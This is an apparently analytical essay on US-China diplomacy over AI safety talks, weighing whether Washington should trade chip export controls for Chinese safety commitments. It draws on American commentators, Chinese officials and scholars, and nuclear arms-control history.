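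The study has very little bearing on technical talks with China. Xi has no visible challenger whom a meeting between specialists could discourage, and China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Trump also met Xi three times in 2026, so an incident channel could add little to the standing Xi gained from those summits. Talks might do more for China's image in countries choosing whose AI to buy. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and Washington would also gain from looking responsible.

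### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire distrusts Beijing's motives but still thinks the two governments can talk. He says the Chinese government has long sought AI safety talks, contrary to the usual picture of Washington as the eager side. According to Domino Theory, he also thinks Beijing sees the American desire for talks as a chance to extract concessions. These claims can both be true if Beijing wants the meetings themselves and Washington wants what they might produce.

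Washington's leverage depends on why Beijing wants the meetings. If Beijing wants them only as a route to chips, it has little reason to join a dialogue limited to safety and may stay away. If it also wants a calmer relationship or more prestige, Washington can exclude chips and concede nothing. Events since September fit the second possibility better, because Beijing agreed to a dialogue even though Greer had ruled out any bargaining over controls that protect national security.

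McGuire says the United States and China share an interest in preventing terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, but he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States. He puts the gap at about eight months, which is small enough for China to believe it can catch up. So China has little reason to accept limits on its own AI, and Washington could not verify its compliance if it did.

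He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. Mark Beall, who used to direct AI strategy at the Pentagon, recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that when he mentioned American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

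McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. It could wait for an accident to frighten Beijing, much as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline and limiting nuclear tests within nine months. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. McGuire prefers the third option, combined with talks that cover safety but not export controls.

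McGuire argues that if the American lead were that large, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat to its security and would welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on the United States. China would have little leverage in those talks, and it would keep its promises because Washington's better models could detect cheating and help punish it. In bargaining terms, McGuire wants to worsen China's disagreement point, the outcome it faces without a deal, until China becomes the eager side on safety as well.

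### Would a wider lead make Beijing accept limits?

Tighter controls may not widen the lead that much. Chinese laboratories stayed within months of American ones through more than three years of controls. McGuire replies that the effect grows as models need more computing power. He told Sebastian Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that Huawei would make at most about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans it would be 17 times worse in two years. McGuire concedes that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Better American models therefore help Chinese companies too.

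Even if the lead grew, China analysts disagree about how Beijing would respond. Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times in September that China appeared more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind, which supports McGuire. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of any deal that might lock them into second place. Kimmel sees the same attitude in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating while behind.

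McGuire's evidence about arms control fits Zhao's account at least as well as it fits his own. If Chinese strategists believe that concessions to a stronger rival ruined the Soviet Union, they may respond to a longer American lead by building faster.

The nuclear history is mixed as well. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The hotline and test ban of 1963 fit McGuire's argument better, because the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, though he attributes those agreements to the Cuban missile crisis. When the two countries first limited long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union had more land-based ones than the United States.

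McGuire's argument also requires Washington to build a lead and then be willing to give some of it up. He expects Beijing to want limits on American AI but doesn't explain why Washington would accept any, and he told Mallaby that a larger lead is always better than a smaller one. A government that believed this would have no reason to accept a limit that reduced its lead, and Beijing, knowing that, would have less reason to negotiate.

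McGuire's case for combining pressure with narrow talks is stronger. He points out that Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated during the Cold War on devices that stop a stolen nuclear weapon from being armed, while opposing each other on almost everything else. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen days after the November 2026 chip rule, so the rule evidently didn't end the conversation. This is evidence that pressure and talks can coexist, but not that pressure makes Beijing accept limits.

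### Trading chips for safety

Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023. He changed his mind after a book tour of China, and argued that the controls had failed and that the two countries needed a safety agreement, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). In about 30 conversations over eight days, Chinese researchers and executives raised AI safety without being asked. He doesn't claim they speak for the government, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating.

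Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, but he told The Wire China that loosening or removing them would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured an agreement to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. Under the agreement, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

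Beijing would give up a lot in the deal, because almost all Chinese models are open and Chinese companies use that openness to spread their technology at home and abroad. In the earlier notation, *b* is probably negative, so part of any American concession would compensate Beijing for this loss rather than reward it for stubbornness.

Mallaby's view that the controls achieve little creates a problem for his proposal. If they barely slow China, lifting them gives Beijing little in return for a large sacrifice. His partial answer is that the controls have badly disrupted some of China's most important companies and that Beijing regards them as aggression. Removing them could therefore be worth more to Beijing than the effect on advanced models suggests.

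The trade makes sense only if Beijing would gain more from the chips than Washington would lose. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned Congress that selling H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", and that Beijing intended to approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Washington would therefore probably have to offer better chips, which it has more reason to withhold.

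Washington also can't take back chips once it has delivered them, whereas Beijing could lift a ban on open-weight models the following year. Rented computing would be a safer concession, because an American provider could cut it off if Beijing broke the agreement. McGuire concedes that this was once an argument for letting Chinese companies rent, although Mallaby doubts that providers could always tell which customers were Chinese. The November rule restricted renting instead, but it also gave Washington a new restriction it could relax.

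Anthropic wants tighter controls. In a May 2026 policy memo, it argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products with less safety testing and both governments will hesitate to regulate, according to Domino Theory. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a forum in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that a government commission full of industry insiders recommended tighter chip controls in 2021. Nvidia had the opposite interest because it wanted to sell to China.

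The argument could still be right, but its weakest point is the assumption that companies with a comfortable lead would spend the extra time on safety. They could instead use it to extend the lead or compete with one another.

Paul Triolo replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper work on safety would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. A strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes, he wrote, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". In Triolo's view, Chinese cooperation is easy to lose, so Washington has to show restraint to keep it, at least in how it talks about China. The Shenzhen meeting is some evidence against him, because Beijing kept talking after the controls tightened. But his claim is about how frank Chinese engineers and officials will be, which outsiders can't see.

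Bessent thinks the American lead in AI makes talks possible. He told CNBC in May that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. But the United States also led in 2025, when there were no official AI talks. The change in 2026 was Washington's alarm over Mythos. Despite the lead, Bessent still had to ask China to join an alert system. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The lead may still explain why he could leave chips out of the proposal.

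### Free talks and threats

Singer rejects any deal trading chips for Chinese safety commitments, but he thinks China now has its own reasons to discuss extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. If Singer is right that both sides are now concerned, neither government needs to demand concessions in return for a narrow conversation.

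MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and want no negotiation at all. Under their proposal, specialists would regularly exchange what they know about testing and controlling models, and neither government would make its actions depend on the other's. Washington would not use the talks to slow Chinese AI or press China to abandon open models. This protects both sides from linkage, because neither would be seeking a concession that the other could withhold. But it leaves out the agreement that Mallaby most wants. It also suits an exchange of testing methods better than an incident channel, which would need the two governments to agree on which incidents require a call.

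Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for talks by their value and the chance of progress. The seven former American officials rated only two above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The six people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic on nearly every topic. Kimmel recruited the former officials from his own contacts and the others partly through referrals, so the poll is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that Americans who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from talks and would concede less to get them.

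Like Singer, Beall wants narrow talks, but he also wants competition as fierce as McGuire does. He says the Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he met complained about export controls, remote computing and trade blacklists, in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. He would discuss managing risk but concede nothing on the three complaints. He thinks the Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington lacked leverage. But a lack of pressure is a poor explanation, because the chip controls were 19 months old by then and American officials had tightened them the previous autumn.

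Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want an agreement to slow AI development in both countries. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is almost the opposite of what McGuire expects. They therefore think Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat would give Beijing more to lose by refusing, as the prospect of sanctions did before the 2015 cyber agreement. But it would also mean giving up separation, and Beijing can retaliate, since China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

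In the table below, the entries on who wants talks more are partly inferences, because several of these people never address the question directly.

| Who | Which side wants talks more | What Washington should offer or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Beijing wants the meetings, Washington the results | Refuse chips and tighten controls |
| Beall | Beijing | Refuse chips; name an official to coordinate on shared risks |
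| Bessent | Beijing, because it is behind | Keep the lead and restrict rented computing |
| Mallaby | Both have reason to, but Washington should take the initiative | Consider looser chip controls for a firm agreement |
| Triolo | Unclear; Beijing could easily lose interest | Avoid hostile language and weigh the diplomatic cost of new controls |
| Singer | Both, on extreme risks | Refuse chips and share testing methods |
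| MacCarthy and Schonander | Neither needs to want them more | Exchange information, with no concessions |
| Goldstein and Salib | Washington, for a slowdown | Accept limits on both sides and threaten throttling |

### What Congress would accept

Senators are not split along party lines over the talks. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was not opposed but needed to see the details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Blumenthal was the most sceptical of the three. None of them named a concession he would make to get the talks.

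Senators from both parties criticised the administration's decision in July 2025 to approve sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called it a mistake and guessed that "some CEOs talked the president into it". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also saw it as a favour to a giant corporation. But Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, thought that blocking the H20 might help Chinese chipmakers take the market. These senators were arguing about Nvidia and Chinese industry, and there were no AI talks at the time for which chip sales could have been a concession.

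In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit what any president could offer. As Esposito and Sergi describe it, the bill would give each chamber of Congress 30 days to review, and potentially block, a licence to export advanced AI chips to an adversary. It would also require the government to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. By Schelling's reasoning, this could strengthen American negotiators because they could offer nothing better than the H200.

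## Chinese accounts of why Washington wants talks

American critics such as McGuire say that Beijing sees Washington's wish for AI talks as a chance to extract concessions. Chinese officials and scholars describe American motives differently, and their statements carry unequal weight. Leaders and ministries speak for the government, while state media and ministry-affiliated institutes speak for it less directly. University scholars speak only for themselves, but they are usually the most specific, and some write with American readers in mind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for instance, published her September 2026 proposals for the talks in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and her centre's website carries a Chinese translation.

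### Competing at lower risk

One long-standing Chinese complaint is that Washington wants to make competition with China less dangerous so that it can keep competing. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, voiced it bluntly in March 2023, when the Biden administration was calling for "guardrails" to stop competition turning into conflict. He said Washington really wanted China not to respond when attacked, and that if the Americans did not brake, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". His ministry also objected to defining the whole relationship by competition.

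The complaint makes sense in bargaining terms. Suppose fear of an AI accident helps keep Washington from tightening its chip controls further. An agreement that made accidents less likely would weaken that restraint, so Beijing could lose from talks that worked as intended. This would lower *b*, the value of the talks to the less eager side, and part of any chip concession would then compensate Beijing for that loss. But accidents would hurt China too, and it is hard to point to a case where this fear led Washington to soften a chip decision.

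Recent Chinese writing on the subject is milder. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that Washington wants to keep AI competition "stable and manageable" and avoid an arms race that drains its resources. It doesn't call this a trick, and it recommends guardrails too. Three research assistants wrote the article, so it shows what a Chinese university will publish but very little about what the government thinks. But Xi also said in Shenzhen that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Beijing evidently accepts managing a rivalry but objects when Washington sets the terms.

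### Limits that protect the leader

Jake Sullivan has said that the Chinese see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". That is an American's reading, and his own government's first AI talks with Beijing had gone badly, but the Chinese record partly supports him. McGuire says that Chinese military strategists think great powers use arms control to protect their advantages. The Chinese government said much the same in 1963, when it called the partial nuclear test ban, which Washington, Moscow and London had just negotiated, a fraud meant to preserve their nuclear monopoly. China had no bomb at the time and tested its first the following year.

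In 1996, however, Beijing signed a ban on all nuclear tests, although it had carried out only 45 and the United States more than 1,000. It had just finished a last series of tests. The two episodes suggest that Beijing rejects limits that would stop it acquiring a capability, but may accept them once it thinks it has enough. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders think their AI models have reached that point.

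Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in an article on 13 September 2026 that the leading AI powers could cite their own security as a reason to restrict technology, and could keep control of industry standards to themselves, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks themselves could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Because the account is not a ministry, Beijing can let it air a position without having to defend it.

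State media were harsher that month about American company leaders who wanted to slow AI development. China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called them a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These attacks were aimed at companies, so they are weak evidence of Chinese views on official talks. China Daily's main complaint was that a global safety framework without China would not be global, which is an argument for including China. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, likewise concludes that Beijing wants an equal seat in setting AI standards.

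In the Trivium China podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy, says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. This would explain why a proposal to slow down or to restrict open-weight models looks like a trap to Beijing, while an alert line doesn't have to. Washington was not proposing a slowdown. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

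Chinese companies also have less reason to fear losing control of AI soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that they are working on AI systems that improve themselves, but lack computing power and so think a runaway process is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, he writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026). If he is right, American chip controls may reduce Beijing's demand for talks about loss of control, because slowing Chinese laboratories makes that danger seem more distant. McGuire expects tighter controls to have the opposite effect, because he thinks Beijing would come to fear American models. Both could happen at once, since a government can worry about a rival's systems without worrying about its own.

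### Chinese reasons for talking

Beijing has reasons of its own to want talks. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to safety. He called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for keeping AI under human control at all times (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The wording about human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi announced in October 2023, so the prominence he gave safety is better evidence of concern than that wording.

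Chen's September article is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles Times account suggests. The newspaper presented it as a warning about runaway AI, but in the Bloomberg account that The Business Times carried, Chen was mostly worried about people using AI against China. He wrote of "hostile forces" waging "cognitive warfare" with deepfakes and social media bots, and of foreign intelligence agencies using AI to collect state secrets. Washington is presumably among the adversaries he meant, so these fears give China more reason to guard against the Americans than to talk to them.

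Chen also called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but a government can build one without foreign help. His warning that AI is getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws comes closest to what Bessent wants to discuss. In April he had listed technological competition between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, alongside espionage and terrorism, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

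A think tank linked to Chen's ministry was more open to cooperation. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of AI's rapid progress. According to aisafetychina, the essay said that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance. This view flatters both governments and would give Beijing a reason to attend talks even if it expected no concessions on chips.

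Fu Ying and Zhao Hai, neither of whom holds government office, were calling for cooperation before Mythos appeared. Washington was not interested then, so they could hardly have been reacting to American eagerness. Tsinghua researchers had identified promising subjects even earlier, soon after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks. They expected the most from cooperation on using AI in social governance and in fighting crime and terrorism, according to CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Their interest in crime and terrorism overlaps with Bessent's later concern about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models.

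Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at Biden's National Security Council, remembers Beijing as more reluctant. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he says the administration pushed hard to get AI safety on the leaders' agenda in 2023 and at first got "the cold shoulder", partly because the Chinese were unhappy about export controls. He says they agreed when they realised that the world expected the two countries to lead and that talking had little downside. His recollection suggests that Washington was more eager before the Woodside summit than the public record shows, but also that Beijing agreed without getting looser controls.

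Beijing's behaviour in November 2026 is better evidence that it wanted the talks to continue. In Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced the new chip rule, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed the rule, so Xi had an obvious opportunity to make AI talks conditional on chip policy, but he called for more talks instead.

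He may have been asking for meetings rather than information. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to tighten its control of open-weight models, but she expects, from its handling of COVID-19, that it would not share what happened. An incident channel would be much less useful to Washington if Beijing went silent in the emergencies the channel was meant for.

### How Chinese scholars would arrange the talks

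Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and would start with narrow subjects. The two governments could draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, for example against certain kinds of critical infrastructure, and set up a technical working group that meets regularly. For emergencies, she would start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and later develop them into a formal crisis line.

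She points out that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. An official who receives an alert may therefore not understand it. She proposes connecting policymakers with technical experts and letting researchers from both countries meet without fear of harming their careers or future travel. Some of these ideas may be partly American, since her centre and the American think tank Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026).

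Xiao makes one request that affects American policy, saying it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". This concession seems small if meetings are rare, because Washington could adopt the same measure a few weeks later, but it grows as meetings become more frequent. Trump and Xi or their deputies met in September and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December, so a month without new restrictions before each meeting would have covered much of the autumn. Washington did not hold back in this way before Shenzhen.

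Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 agreement about human control of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could join it, and the two governments could add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the governments would have to agree on which uses to forbid. He also wants to discuss civilian problems such as youth employment. Sun told AFP that keeping difficult issues such as exports of high-end chips for separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

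Sun and Washington would both separate chips from the AI dialogue, but Sun would move them to another meeting, whereas Greer said in September that advanced chips were not part of the negotiations at all. If an American quotes Sun in support of separation, Beijing will probably ask when the other meeting will take place. The two governments have also made Sun's plan harder to follow by holding the AI dialogue within the trade consultations.

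In a piece published on 14 May, during Trump's visit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed making reciprocity the first rule. The two sides would exchange incident reports and methods for testing models and detecting deepfakes, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk rules that Washington had defined alone. At about the same time, according to Fudan University, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then offer these to the world. Cai was therefore objecting to something an American official was actually proposing.

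She would also limit the talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, autonomous systems that escape control, and AI in nuclear command. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wants developing countries to have a say. The foreign ministry has taken similar positions. In September it described the new dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These scholars don't make their plans conditional on looser chip controls, although Cai's limits would rule out the American restrictions on rented computing.

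### Whether Beijing sees leverage in American eagerness

No Chinese leader, ministry or prominent scholar seems to have said publicly that Washington's eagerness for AI talks gives Beijing leverage. This claim comes mostly from Americans, who infer it from Chinese behaviour, especially in Geneva.

The Fudan researchers come closest to the idea that asking for talks gives Beijing leverage. They say Bessent stressed the American lead to make clear that raising AI showed confidence, not weakness. They have evidently noticed that asking for talks can look weak, but they do not say that it was weak or that Beijing should demand something in return for attending. They also think his praise for China's AI industry left Washington room to manoeuvre, so in their account he was bargaining quite skilfully.

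Chinese state media have written openly about leverage on other issues. In May 2019, during Trump's first trade war, a People's Daily commentary discussed American dependence on Chinese rare earths and warned Washington not to underestimate China's ability to strike back. If commentators thought AI talks gave Beijing a similar advantage, at least some of them would probably mention it. Their silence is modest evidence that the idea isn't common in China. It could also be deliberate, since a government with leverage may prefer not to advertise it, and it doesn't show what is discussed in private.

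Xiao draws nearly the opposite lesson from the imbalance. She says that Washington has expressed a strong interest in discussing shared risks from advanced AI, while Beijing has yet to publish a clear agenda or specific objectives. As a result, the United States has shaped many of the proposed subjects. Being less eager can therefore be a disadvantage, because the side that wants the talks prepares them and chooses the topics. For example, Washington asked for an incident channel, and the two governments agreed to set one up.

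### Chip demands as conviction and as tactic

A Chinese demand for looser chip controls can express a sincere view that chips and AI safety belong together. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports this reading, since it both called for testing AI systems according to their risk and opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing published it seven months before the Geneva talks and addressed it to every country, so it was not just an opening bid. But it came out the day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

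The link also fits Chinese security doctrine. The State Council's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a white paper on national security, has a chapter on strengthening security through development and pursuing development in security. An official trained in this doctrine could regard a policy that holds back China's AI industry as a threat to China's security, and find it strange to discuss AI risks without discussing that policy. Xi made the same connection in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Minh Phương (2026) reports in *Trung Quốc* that Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the objection on 13 November while calling for more cooperation on AI.

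But officials who believe the controls are unjust can still use that complaint to bargain, and they may press it hardest when they think Washington is most likely to give way. A diplomat who believes in the principle and a trade official who wants the chips can also make the same demand. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the demand would remain if China no longer gained from making it.

One test is whether Beijing accepts what the link implies for China. If chips matter to safety, both governments should be willing to discuss large computing clusters, including Chinese ones. Cai's warning against treating cloud services as a security matter suggests that at least some scholars would resist. If Beijing did too, it would be linking the subjects only where the link helps it. It could still be sincere, but about China's right to develop rather than the technical causes of danger.

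The Fudan researchers give a different reason for linking chips to AI talks, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. They seem to mean that a government trying to hold China back is hard to believe when it talks about shared safety, and that changing the chip rules would visibly prove goodwill. On this view, a concession works as a signal, so it has to be something an insincere government would be unwilling to do, even if it has little value to China. Washington could test whether Beijing wants a signal or a material benefit by offering either a public gesture of little commercial value or a valuable change that it would not announce.

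The H200 suggests how difficult such a test would be. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had approved purchases by around ten Chinese companies, of up to 75,000 chips each. Later that month, the Fudan researchers wrote that Nvidia had not delivered any. They explained that the American government took a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Accepting these terms could also mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Beijing might have accepted them if it only wanted more computing power, but it also wants customers for its own chipmakers, which already had more than 41% of domestic shipments of AI accelerators in 2025. Its reluctance may therefore owe more to industrial policy than to principle.

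The timing of Chinese demands is also mixed evidence. Washington asked for the incident channel in September and made AI a focus of the Shenzhen trip, yet Beijing left chips out of its list of results in Washington and its account of Shenzhen. Purely tactical demands should have grown louder at that point, but a purely sincere government would not have gone quiet either. Meanwhile, the commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures over the November rule. Beijing therefore seems to have fought over chips through one ministry while its leader discussed AI safety, which is close to the separation Sun recommended.

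Private negotiating records would be the most useful evidence, as they were for Nixon's arms talks. Instructions to drop the chip demand in return for tariff relief would show that it was mainly a bargaining move, while instructions to refuse any text that treated safety apart from access to technology would show that Beijing really believed the two belonged together. Without such records, Washington could test that belief by proposing a session on how computing power relates to AI risk, covering both countries' data centres but offering no change to the rules. Beijing would have good reason to accept if it holds that belief, and much less reason if it only wants the chips.
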